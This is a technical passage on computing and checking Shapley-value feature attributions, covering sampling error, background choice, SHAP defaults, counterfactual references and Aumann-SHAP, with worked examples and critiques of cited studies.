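Measuring the error is usually better than relying on the bound. We can split the budget into independent batches, say ten of 5,000 queries each, and estimate all the values from each batch. The standard error of a feature's average is the standard deviation of its ten estimates divided by √10. If a small pilot gives a standard error of 0.02 and we need 0.005, the full run needs about 16 times as many queries as the pilot, because the error scales inversely with the square root of the number of queries. To compare two features, we can take the difference between their estimates in each batch and compute the standard error of the average difference, since the two features' errors may be correlated.

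The R function *permshap* does something similar when a model has more than eight features. It samples until the values are precise enough or it reaches an iteration limit, and it reports standard errors. According to an older package manual hosted by the R Project, the values are precise enough when the largest standard error, divided by the range of the values, falls below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 and values between −0.1 and 0.3, the largest standard error must fall below 0.004. That is precise enough for the leading features but not for ranking two minor ones that differ by 0.002.

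The next step is to repeat the whole explanation with new random seeds, which catches variation that the batches may miss, such as variation from an early step that selects which features to keep. The seed itself is worth checking, because Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed for drawing coalitions had no effect when the software sampled them.

The next step is to compare the top-ranked features across runs, because most readers focus on these. A simple measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features that appear in every list divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two top-three lists with two features in common have a coefficient of 2/4, or 0.5. Small errors can change which features make the list. If the third and fourth features have values of 0.051 and 0.050, an error of 0.002 can swap them.

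All of these checks can miss bias, because an estimator with the same error on every run has small standard errors and a stable ranking. One way to detect bias is to train a tree ensemble on the same data, compute its exact Shapley values from a background sample, and compare them with the estimator's values for the same ensemble at the planned budget. Both calculations must use the same background rows and the same output, such as log-odds. Path-dependent values are unsuitable because they are the Shapley values of a different game. A neural network may have stronger interactions than the trees, so passing this test is encouraging but not conclusive.

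### Why a correct total is not evidence

People often check that the Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. For most estimators, including permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, this check doesn't measure accuracy, because they force the total to be correct no matter how inaccurate the individual values are.

The sum of the estimated Shapley values helps measure error when the method doesn't force that sum to be correct, for example when it samples each feature separately. If the sum of n estimates is off by g, their Euclidean error is at least g/√n. A correct sum is only weak evidence of accuracy, because errors in different features can cancel. When the method forces the sum to be correct, a mismatch usually comes from a coding mistake or from confusing probabilities with log-odds.

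### Stable values can still be wrong

In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) studied how much KernelSHAP's explanations vary when only the sampled coalitions change. They used eight data sets with 12 to 57 features and several types of model. For each data set, they explained ten test inputs 20 times each and compared the four features kept in each explanation. On one input from a data set of dried beans, with a budget of 200 queries, the Jaccard coefficient over the 20 runs was 0.74.

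The variation comes from the way KernelSHAP chooses coalitions, which can be grouped into layers. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with one feature present or one missing, layer 2 those with two present or two missing, and so on. With 15 features and 1,200 queries, KernelSHAP completes the first two layers and then draws the other 960 coalitions at random from the remaining layers. ST-SHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP, also completes layer 3, which takes 910 queries, and draws only the last 50 coalitions at random, from layer 4.

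ST-SHAP was generally more stable. Its Jaccard coefficient was 1.0 whenever the budget exactly filled one or more layers, because every run then queries the same coalitions.

Using layer 1 alone takes 2n queries, plus one each for the empty and full coalitions. Each feature's value is the average of what it adds on its own and what the full coalition loses without it, plus an adjustment, the same for every feature, that makes the values sum to the correct total. Suppose a model has four features and its score is 30 when the first three are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 10, 10, 10 and 0. Layer 1 gives 11.25 to each of the first three features and −3.75 to the fourth, which the model doesn't use. The layer 1 values are the same in every run and add up to 30.

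Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 values with exact Shapley values on five data sets, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the estimates are no better than giving every feature the same value. For Boston house prices, the average R² was at least 0.98 for all three models tested. The average was 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data and −0.07 for a support vector machine on the bean data, with medians of 0.21 and 0.51. The credit card result covers only ten inputs. These results are too uneven to use layer 1 without checking it against known values, although Kelodjou and colleagues call it an appealing choice for very large data sets.

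### Variation from the background sample

Drawing a new background sample changes the game, so more queries can't remove the variation that sampling causes. In an earlier example, a linear model adds 3 points per year of age, so age contributes 30 points for a 50-year-old in a population with a mean age of 40. Regression finds the value exactly for any given background. But if ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the mean age of 100 random rows has a standard error of 1.5 years, which gives the value a standard error of 4.5 points. With 1,000 rows, the value's standard error is still 1.4 points.

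One can measure the two kinds of variation separately by drawing several background samples and running the explanation several times on each. The spread among runs with the same background is sampling error. After subtracting the sampling error left in each background's average, the remaining spread between those averages comes from the background. The model must stay fixed, since retraining is a third source of variation.

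Hwang and colleagues use the term explanation multiplicity for cases where repeated runs give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They trained five types of model on four data sets and explained each test input with five different background samples of 100 rows, which gives ten pairs of runs per input. The next table shows how often the top three features differed between paired runs for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data that had the most disagreement on every data set.

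| Data set | Rows | Features | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

KernelSHAP used up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten features. The disagreement on three of the data sets therefore comes from the background. On German Credit, it comes from both the background and the sampling of coalitions.

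On the Give Me Some Credit data set, even the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. *Compress then explain*, a method that chooses background rows to represent the training data more closely, reduced this to 32.0%. For several types of model on this data set, rankings varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

The study also measured the ordinary distance between the two lists of values, which flagged almost no pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such distances can hide instability, but part of the contrast comes from their thresholds. The threshold for rankings corresponds to a mild shuffling of a shared order, and the one for the top three counts any change of membership. The threshold for distances is based on how far apart two independent random divisions of credit would be. For Give Me Some Credit that threshold is about 0.125, whereas a typical run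 was only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the values computed with the full training data. The changes in ranking are real, but many of them probably involve features with nearly equal values, and presenting those features as tied would be more honest.

Summarising the background with k-means, which replaces the training rows with a few cluster centres, made the runs agree much better with one another but moved them away from the full-background values. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons with k-means, against 6% with random rows. This mistake is easy to make because the SHAP library's documentation suggests k-means for larger problems. The documentation for Alibi, another explanation library, passes on a recommendation to use 200 to 1,000 rows that cover the whole range of the data.

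### What the default settings do

SHAP's KernelExplainer uses 2n + 2,048 queries by default. In its older interface, SHAP's PermutationExplainer goes through ten random orders and their reverses, with 2(n + 1) queries for each pair. (The newer interface takes a limit on evaluations instead.)

| Queries per explanation | 50 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| KernelExplainer | 2,148 | 3,048 |
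| PermutationExplainer, older interface | 1,020 | 10,020 |
| 1,000 queries per feature | 50,000 | 500,000 |

KernelExplainer's budget of 2n + 2,048 queries hardly grows with the number of features, n. Layer 1 takes 2n queries, which leaves 2,048 for everything else. Layer 2 alone has 2,450 coalitions with 50 features and 249,500 with 500. PermutationExplainer has a budget proportional to the number of features and can report error bounds if the user turns them on.

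Since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer selects only ten features by default, so at least 40 of 50 features receive a value of zero. A zero may therefore come from this setting even if the model uses the feature. The values still add up to the full difference, so the selected features receive any credit that the others should have had. To get all 50 values, users have to change the setting *l1_reg*, for example to *num_features(50)*.

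### Choosing a method

The table below combines these compute requirements with the comparisons in earlier sections. Time per query includes the runs for all background rows. The cut-offs are rough, so a pilot on the actual model is a better guide where two methods are close.

| Model | Features | Time per query | Explanations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or additive | Any | Any | Any | Closed formula |
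| Trees whose outputs are added | Any | Any | Any | Exact tree algorithm with a background sample |
| Any other | Up to about 13 | Up to 0.1 seconds | A few | Query every coalition |
| Any other | 14 to a few hundred | Under 0.1 seconds | Up to hundreds | Paired Leverage SHAP, or OddSHAP with well over ten queries per feature |
| Any other | 14 to about 100 | 0.1 seconds or more | A few | ShapleyOG |
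| Neural network | Up to a few hundred | Any | Thousands, from one unchanged model | FastSHAP, checked against long sampling runs on some inputs |
| Neural network | Hundreds or more | Too slow for sampling | Any | DeepSHAP, as a rough approximation |
| Language model | Hundreds of words or more | 0.1 seconds or more | A few | Group the words into sentences or documents, then choose by the number of groups |

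## Using counterfactual inputs as the reference

People who have been refused a loan usually want to know what would have led to approval. Shapley values computed against an average background instead show what sets the applicant apart from a typical one.

Take the model 20 + 30a + 10b + 20ac again, but suppose that a high score is now good and that the lender accepts anyone with 50 or more. An applicant with none of the three features scores 20, so the lender refuses her. Negative values count against her:

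| Reference | Average score of the reference | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accepted input (1,1,1) | 80 | −40 | −10 | −10 |
| The nearest accepted input, (1,0,0) | 50 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mix of (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) | 50 | −20 | −5 | −5 |

Acquiring a would raise her score to 50 and get her the loan, while acquiring both b and c would raise it only to 30. The nearest accepted input differs from hers only in a, so a receives all 30 missing points. The mix's average score equals that input's score, so its values have the same total, but a third of that total goes to b and c. Half of the mix consists of applicants exactly like her, and comparing her with them gives zeros, so the mix's values are half those in the first row.

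An average background can even give a feature the opposite sign from a counterfactual one. Suppose another model adds a point for every €1,000 of income, and a refused applicant earns €40,000. Her income gets +10 and seems to need no attention if the reference is the average applicant, who earns €30,000, but it gets −5 if the reference is similar applicants who were accepted and earn €45,000.

### Counterfactual SHAP

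Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, replace the shared background with counterfactual inputs chosen for each person. They keep the marginal rule, so any algorithm for marginal values still works. The counterfactual inputs are the K training cases nearest to the explained input that receive the other decision, usually with K = 100. Distance is the sum of the percentile differences over all features. Because these neighbours are real cases, the method avoids the implausible inputs that many counterfactual generators produce.

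A suitable background is one of two conditions they give for using Shapley values as advice. The other is that the model is monotone, meaning that raising a given feature always moves the output in the same direction. A lender's model might not be monotone, for example if it gives the highest scores to people who use a moderate share of their credit limit. An applicant who uses too little and one who uses too much could then both get a Shapley value of −10 for credit use, although the first should borrow more and the second less.

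For models that are not monotone, Albini and colleagues add a derived trend to each Shapley value, which is a sign giving the direction of change, based on an average over the counterfactual inputs. If the accepted neighbours earn more than the applicant, the trend for income is upwards. If some earn more and others earn less, a single sign cannot show that the applicant could move in either direction.

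The trend also doesn't show how much a feature would have to change. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) gives the example of a Mr Smith, who is refused a loan. He learns from an attribution that his low income was relevant to the refusal, and from a counterfactual that another €10,000 would have secured the loan.

### What remains of the usual properties

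The values still add up to the explained output minus the average output of the reference inputs, and a feature that the model ignores receives zero. If all the counterfactual inputs lie on the decision boundary, the values add up to the explained output minus the threshold. Nearest neighbours usually lie somewhat beyond the boundary, so Albini and colleagues also tested a version that moves each neighbour in a straight line towards the explained input until it reaches the boundary. This brought the neighbours' average output to within about 0.08 of the threshold, in log-odds, on all three of their data sets, but hardly changed how well the explanations performed.

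Additivity holds only for a fixed background. The exact tree algorithm still works because it sums over the trees after we choose the background. But we can no longer explain the sum of two models by adding their separate explanations, since each model has its own decision boundary and therefore its own counterfactual inputs.

### Scoring an explanation by the cost of acting on it

To test whether an explanation helps someone reverse a decision, Albini and colleagues define a score called counterfactual-ability. They calculate it by simulating a person who follows the explanation:

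1. Choose up to k features that count most against the person, ignoring any that count in the person's favour.
2. Move these features together along a straight line, in the directions given by the trends. Their relative speeds are either proportional to their Shapley values or random.
3. Stop where the decision first changes.
4. Add up how far the features have moved in percentiles. The score is this cost with a minus sign, or minus infinity if the decision never changes.

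Suppose a score rises by 1 point per percentile of income and half a point per percentile of savings, and an applicant is 12 points short. An applicant who changes only the top-ranked feature must move 12 percentiles if the explanation ranks income first, or 24 if it ranks savings first. If the applicant changes both, raising income twice as fast as savings, income rises by 9.6 percentiles and savings by 4.8, for a total of 14.4, which is more than the 12 needed with income alone. An explanation that lists more features can therefore rate worse, because the simulated person spreads effort over all of them.

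The tests used boosted trees trained on home equity credit lines (23 features), Lending Club loans (20) and wine quality (11), and covered up to 4,000 adverse predictions per data set. The competing backgrounds were random samples of 100 rows from the whole training set, from cases with a different recorded outcome, or from cases with a different predicted outcome. The table compares Counterfactual SHAP, with 100 neighbours, against the strongest competitor, the sample with a different predicted outcome. Each number is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

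| Features changed (k) | Home equity credit | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

The paper reports that Counterfactual SHAP beats the baselines on all three data sets, but with one feature it loses on two of them. Most of its gains are modest. Without ties, a difference of 6.3 would mean winning about 53% of cases and losing 47%.

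The results also depend on the number of neighbours. With only the nearest neighbour, the result for five features on the home equity data fell to −31.7. One accepted case is easy to understand as a contrast, but it describes little of the decision boundary. With 1,000 neighbours, the result for five features on the wine data was −37.0.

### Does the score favour Counterfactual SHAP?

Counterfactual SHAP used trends derived for each input, while its competitors used one global trend per feature, based on the feature's correlation with the recorded outcome. The comparison therefore tests the backgrounds and the trends together. Giving every method the same trends would separate the two effects.

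The wine result with 1,000 neighbours suggests that the directions have a large effect. If only the background mattered, the two methods should perform more similarly as the number of neighbours grows, because the background becomes more like the competitor's. But Counterfactual SHAP fell far behind. Better directions are probably not the whole explanation, however, because the paper's abstract also claims an advantage for monotone tree ensembles, where the right direction is the same for everyone.

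The score also measures the difficulty of a change in percentiles, the same units used to select the neighbours. Albini and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced the sum of the movements with their Euclidean length, and with either rule for the relative speeds. But these variants still treat a ten-percentile change in income as equally hard as a ten-percentile change in any other feature. In the method's favour, its simulated changes also ended in regions with more training cases nearby than those of the competitors. The tests involved no people, so they don't show that real applicants would choose better actions.

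### Necessary and sufficient features

Counterfactual searches can also test ordinary attributions. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, call a feature's value necessary to the extent that changing this feature alone produces counterfactuals. They call it sufficient to the extent that holding it fixed prevents them:

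$$\text{necessity}_j=p(\text{only } j \text{ may change}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}_j=p(\text{all may change})-p(j \text{ is fixed})$$

Here p is the share of requested counterfactuals that the search finds. For the applicant at (0,0,0), lacking a is both necessary and sufficient for the refusal, because changing a alone gets her accepted and changing b, c or both without changing a does not. Lacking b or c is neither necessary nor sufficient, even though both features have negative Shapley values when the reference is (1,1,1).

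They tested the top three features from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions near the explained input. On a German credit data set with 20 features, no top feature had a necessity above 50%, while the other 17 reached almost 100% when they could all change together. The comparison is partly unfair because it sets one feature against 17. On the German data and on census income data, sufficiency was near zero because the search almost always succeeded without changing the top feature.

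Their necessity measure also falls simply because the search has to return several different counterfactuals. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so its necessity cannot exceed 25% when the search must find four. The dominant feature in their Lending Club data, a loan grade, has seven levels, so it cannot yield eight counterfactuals by itself. Necessity is therefore easiest to interpret when the search has to return only one counterfactual.

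Some models do depend heavily on one feature. *GradCFA* (2026) combines counterfactual search with attribution for neural networks, and its most important feature matched SHAP's on all three data sets. On credit approvals, when the search could not change whether the applicant had previously defaulted, it found no counterfactual within its iteration limit. But a high Shapley value does not guarantee such heavy dependence. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also reports that many common explanation methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably.

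### When the two kinds of explanation coincide

Another way to get feature importance from counterfactuals is to count how often each feature changes. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove when this gives the same result as Shapley values, after two adjustments. The Shapley game uses the yes/no decision instead of the score, and each counterfactual divides one unit of credit equally among the features it changes.

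For the refused applicant, the counterfactual (1,1,1) changes three features, so counting changed features gives each one 1/3 of the credit. The Shapley values of the decision give all the credit to a, because having a is enough for acceptance whatever the values of b and c. Both methods give all the credit to a when the counterfactual is (1,0,0).

The second counterfactual is maximally sparse, which means that undoing any of its changes, alone or in combination, restores the original decision. The changed features are therefore interchangeable in the game, so by symmetry they receive equal Shapley values, just as they do when we count changes.

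But the result still depends on which sparse counterfactual we use. In the paper's example, a model returns 1 when x₁ is present together with either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄, and x₅ has no effect on the output. All five features are present in the input, and the counterfactual removes them all. The Shapley values for x₁ through x₅ are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, while counting gives 1/5 to each feature, including x₅.

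Removing x₁ alone also reverses the decision, as does removing x₂ together with x₃ or x₄. These are the maximally sparse changes. The first gives x₁ all the credit and the other two give it none. (The paper instead lists x₁ with x₂, and x₁ with x₃ and x₄, but neither set meets its own definition, since removing x₁ is enough. The theorem still holds.)

In experiments on credit and census data, Albini and colleagues measured how much feature rankings changed when they made the counterfactuals maximally sparse. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.03 to 0.77 for counts and 0.43 to 0.84 for Shapley values. Counts are more sensitive because they cannot distinguish changes that mattered from those that didn't. Sparse counterfactuals can also be less plausible, as they were on the Lending Club data.

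This is a reason for caution with newer methods that derive feature importance from the changes made in counterfactuals. *FLEX* (2025), for example, does this for single cases, neighbourhoods of similar cases and whole data sets, and works with any counterfactual generator. If the generator makes unnecessary changes, the importance scores can reflect them.

### Using Shapley values to search for counterfactuals

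Shapley values can also guide the search for counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest set of words or recorded actions whose removal would change a classification. In one example, a model predicted that a user was male from the 34 films he had watched. Trying every film, then every pair, and so on, took almost two hours to find a set of six.

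The SHAP-C algorithm ranks the features once with SHAP. It removes the top feature, then the top two, then the top three, until the class changes. With n features this takes at most n further model runs, but the search considers only sets that include every feature down to some rank. If removing the first and third features would be enough to change the class, it may still return all three.

They compared it with LIME-C, which uses LIME's ranking, and SEDC, which repeatedly expands the most promising set by one feature. The tests covered 13 data sets, with a limit of 30 removed features:

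| Result | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases explained, linear models | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Cases explained, nonlinear models | 88.5% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| Longest time for one case | 212 seconds | under 9 seconds | under 9 seconds |

SEDC was usually fastest, with a median below half a second on every data set. It had trouble with some nonlinear models because removing any one feature left the score unchanged, so it had no basis for choosing where to start. SHAP also evaluates removing features in combination, so it can detect these redundant features, but its ranking was not always good enough to find small sets. On the nonlinear model for a dating site, the median set had 5 features with SHAP-C and 2 with SEDC.

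On a fraud data set, SHAP-C explained only 75% of cases with the nonlinear model. With 5,000 samples, the estimated Shapley values were all zero for cases with more than 12 active features. Using 7,000 samples solved the problem, so a failed search can mean that the Shapley estimates need more samples. Across all data sets, Ramon and colleagues preferred LIME-C for its steady performance.

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar search to explain misclassified images. It finds the image feature with the highest Shapley value, replaces it with a similar candidate feature and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the prediction changes. Choosing the highest value again at each step can account for the effects of earlier replacements, but it requires more computation than ranking the features once.

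### The cost and the choice of generator

Counterfactual references take little extra time with nearest neighbours and a fast tree algorithm. On the home equity data, Albini and colleagues needed 646 microseconds per explanation, compared with 597 for a background of 100 random cases with the other prediction. They kept the search short by looking through at most 10,000 training cases.

Generating new inputs can take much longer. If each one takes 500 model runs, generating 100 takes 50,000. That is only 1% of the 5 million runs in the previous section's example of a sampled explanation, but it would make up most of the computation for a fast tree explanation. The process must also be repeated for each person, because each has a different set of counterfactual inputs.

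The choice of counterfactual generator affects the explanation as well as the amount of computation. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues used two generators: DiCE, which looks for a diverse set of counterfactuals, and an older method by Wachter and colleagues, which looks for counterfactuals close to the original input. On the German credit data, the two features that DiCE changed most often were the same in 98% of cases, and LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. LIME ranked the feature that Wachter's method changed most often 16th. The importance scores from Wachter's method agreed more with those from SHAP or LIME than with those from DiCE.

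When two accepted inputs are equally near the applicant, the Shapley values can depend on whether the generator returns one or both. Suppose that either of two features would add the 30 points an applicant needs. If the generator returns only one of the two nearest accepted inputs, the feature changed in that input gets −30 and the other gets 0, but if it returns both, each feature gets −15. Moving the threshold can also change the values, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. If the lender in the running example accepted scores of 30, then (0,1,0) would be as near as (1,0,0), and using both as references would change the values from −30, 0 and 0 to −15, −5 and 0.

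The generator must also be told which features a person can change. If the applicant cannot acquire a, her highest possible score is 30, so she has no recourse at a threshold of 50. A comparison with (1,0,0) would explain the refusal, but she could not act on it.

Counterfactual SHAP also assumes that each person's counterfactual inputs are known. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) points out that this assumption fails in many settings that need global explanations. For example, an auditor with a group of refused applicants and a group of accepted ones may have no basis for matching individuals across the two groups.

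For an individual decision, the best practice is to show the counterfactual inputs alongside the Shapley values. The applicant can then see which inputs theirs were compared with and whether the suggested changes are possible. When a counterfactual changes several features at once, dividing their joint effect among them is a separate problem.

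## Dividing a counterfactual change among the features

An applicant who sees an accepted version of her application may ask which change matters most. In the running example, where the score is 20 + 30a + 10b + 20ac, moving from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) raises it from 20 to 80. Of those 60 points, 20 appear only when a and c have both changed, so we need a rule for dividing them. Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, object that counting how often each feature changes shows neither the size nor the direction of its effect. They instead divide the change in the prediction into individual effects and interactions. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, study the reverse problem of explaining a Shapley value with a counterfactual. They look for the smallest set of records that one data owner would have to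 transfer to another to reverse the order of the two owners' Shapley values.

### The game between two inputs

Let g be the model, x⁰ the original input and x¹ the counterfactual input. The mixed input x^S takes the features in coalition S from x¹ and all the others from x⁰. The value function is

$$V(S)=g(x^S)-g(x^0)$$

This is the single-reference game with the counterfactual as the explained input and the original as the reference. Counterfactual SHAP with one counterfactual input compares the same two inputs in the opposite direction, so it gives the same values with opposite signs.

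Features that have the same value in the original input and the counterfactual are null players, so their Shapley values are zero. If k features change, the exact Shapley values can be computed with 2ᵏ model runs, however many features the model has.

For a set u of changed features, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's interaction, the part of the change that appears only when all of them change, is

$$I_u=\sum_{T\subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|T|}\,V(T)$$

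For two features, this is the effect of changing both minus the effects of changing each alone. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) uses the same formula and relates it to the model's second derivative with respect to both features when the two inputs are close.

An interaction is worth nothing until all its members have changed, so they are interchangeable and the Shapley value gives them equal shares:

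$$\phi_i=\sum_{u\ni i}\frac{I_u}{|u|}$$

Researchers in sensitivity analysis had already used such interactions without dividing them among the inputs. *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020) gives each input a total index that includes all its interactions. This counts the joint effect of a and c twice, as does removing each feature once from the full input.

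Individual effects and interactions depend on the starting point, while Shapley values only change sign when the change is reversed. Going back from (1,1,1) to (0,0,0), the individual effects are −50, −10 and −20, and the interaction of a and c is +20. The Shapley values go from 40, 10 and 10 to −40, −10 and −10.

### Cutting each change into steps

The equal split uses only inputs in which each feature has its old or its new value. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, argue that it should also matter how an interaction builds up in between. Their method works as follows:

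1. Choose an interaction of k features, and let each feature's position run from 0 at its old value to 1 at its new one.
2. Calculate the interaction at intermediate positions, using partly changed features in the formula above. It is 0 while any of the features is still at its old value, and reaches its full size when all have their new values.
3. Cut each feature's move into m equal steps, and treat the km steps as players. The value of a set of steps depends only on how many steps each feature has taken.
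4. Compute the Shapley value of every step and add up the values for each feature.
5. Repeat this for the other interactions, and add each feature's individual effect.

When the input to the model x₁x₂² + x₃ moves from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), the output rises by 2. Feature x₃ contributes 1 on its own, and the interaction of x₁ and x₂ contributes the other 1. The equal split gives x₁ and x₂ 1/2 each for their interaction.

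With two steps per feature, the steps of x₁ and x₂ can come in six equally likely patterns:

| Order of the steps | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₁, x₂ | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| x₁, x₂, x₂, x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₁, x₂ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| x₂, x₁, x₂, x₁ | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| x₂, x₂, x₁, x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **5/12** | **7/12** |

In the second row, for example, the first step of x₁ adds nothing because x₂ is still 0. Its second step raises the product from 0.5 × 0.5² to 1 × 0.5², a gain of 1/8.

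For any m, the share of x₁ is 1/3 + 1/(6m). One step gives the equal split, ten steps give 0.35, and the share approaches 1/3 as m grows. (Belahcen and Mussard report 0.333 at m = 50, but the formula gives 0.337.)

### The straight line in the limit

A random order of many small steps moves all the features forward at nearly the same rate. If we shuffle a thousand steps of x₁ with a thousand of x₂, each feature will have taken about half its steps by the middle of the order. The path therefore stays close to the straight line between the two inputs. Belahcen and Mussard prove that if the interaction r has continuous derivatives, feature i's share approaches

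$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial r}{\partial t_i}(\tau,\dots,\tau)\,d\tau$$

where t_i is the feature's position. In the example, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂², or τ² on the line, and its average is 1/3. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂, or 2τ², which averages 2/3.

This is the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of players. Economists use it to share the cost of a project among people who demand different amounts. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, apply the same rule to neural networks under the name integrated gradients:

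$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i^1-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0+\tau(x^1-x^0)\big)\,d\tau$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that the two formulas are identical. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi had also described cutting features into m "micro features", with integrated gradients as the limit. Belahcen and Mussard add a method for dividing each interaction separately and a faster way to calculate it.

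A feature's shares over all its interactions add up, in the limit, to its integrated gradient for the whole model, because the interactions at any point on the line add up to the model's change at that point. Someone who needs only these totals for a smooth network can therefore use integrated gradients directly. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate them with 20 to 300 calls to the network, without a grid of intermediate inputs.

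The equal split and the straight line often give the same values. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that they do so for additive models with differentiable terms and for plain products of features. Belahcen and Mussard introduce the problem with x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1 and criticise the equal split for giving half of the product to each feature. Their own method also gives half to each here, for any number of steps. The results can differ only when an interaction is more complicated than a plain product, as with x₁x₂².

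### What the grid costs

Treating km steps as players suggests a table of 2ᵏᵐ coalitions. Since only the number of steps taken by each feature matters, there are just (m + 1)ᵏ different positions. Calculating all the shares in one interaction takes about k(m + 1)ᵏ operations. With ten steps per feature:

| Features in the interaction | Positions on the grid | Coalitions of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | about 1 million |
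| 3 | 1,331 | about 1 billion |
| 6 | 1.8 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 26 billion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Each position takes one model run. The number of runs is polynomial in m for a fixed number of features, but exponential in the number of features. Here, each additional feature multiplies the number of runs by 11, compared with 2 for the equal split.

Belahcen and Mussard consider the grid practical for up to about six features. With more features, they suggest dropping interactions that make up less than 0.5% of the total change, or calculating only the interactions of small groups. Beyond ten features, they use permutation sampling on the steps. In their image experiment, 109 changed pixels with ten steps each gave 1,090 players, so 200 random orders took about 218,000 model runs. The equal split would take about 22,000 runs for the same number of orders.

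One suggested rule for choosing m is to start with 5 to 10 steps, depending on the model, and increase the number until no share changes by more than 0.1 percentage points for about three increases in a row. This rule can stop too early because the changes shrink in proportion to 1/m², while the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. For x₁x₂², adding one step at a time, the rule stops at m = 16, when the share of x₁ is 34.4%, about one percentage point above its limit as m grows.

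### What the experiments found

On the German Credit data, Belahcen and Mussard compared the equal split with Aumann-SHAP for 138 applicants with low scores. The counterfactuals changed 2.5 features on average. The two methods ranked the features differently in 17 cases, or 12.3%. Belahcen and Mussard call this rate a faithfulness metric, but it measures only disagreement and doesn't show which ranking is better.

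One applicant's score rose by 0.657 in a counterfactual that changed four features. The equal split attributed 0.333 to having a checking account and 0.177 to credit history, while Aumann-SHAP attributed 0.439 to the checking account and 0.093 to credit history. Part of the difference came from the interaction of these two features. The equal split gave each feature 0.066 for it, while Aumann-SHAP gave 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to credit history.

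This result is hard to interpret because the paper describes both changes as flips of yes/no features, such as having a checking account, and no real applicant has a value in between. For categorical features, Belahcen and Mussard recommend averaging the outputs at the old and new values instead of running the model on invalid inputs. If we do this for both features, their interaction becomes a product of the two positions, which Aumann-SHAP divides equally. The unequal shares must therefore come from running the model on intermediate values of at least one feature.

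The medical example compares a single pair of patients from the UCI Heart Disease data, one healthy and one with heart disease. From the first to the second, cholesterol rises from 240 to 258, maximum heart rate falls from 171 to 157, and a measure of abnormality on the electrocardiogram rises from 0.9 to 2.6. The interaction of all three changes is only 0.0103. The equal split gives cholesterol +0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gives it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard say Aumann-SHAP corrects a sign error that could mislead treatment.

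That goes well beyond the evidence. The negative number is cholesterol's share of one small interaction. The paper doesn't report cholesterol's total contribution, which also includes its individual effect and its interactions with each of the other features. By definition, the three-way interaction disappears if any of the three features returns to its old value, so resetting cholesterol to 240 would remove all 0.0103 of it. Resetting either of the others would do the same, which is a good reason to give all three equal credit. The negative share describes how the model behaves at intermediate values, and a doctor can't use it to predict what would happen if the patient's cholesterol returned to 240.

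The last experiment changed an image of a handwritten 1 into a 7, one pixel at a time, in the order each method suggested:

| Order of the edits | Edits to reach 50% probability of a 7 | Edits to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann-SHAP | 4 | 6 |
| Equal split | 5 | 6 |
| Size of the pixel change | 14 | 21 |

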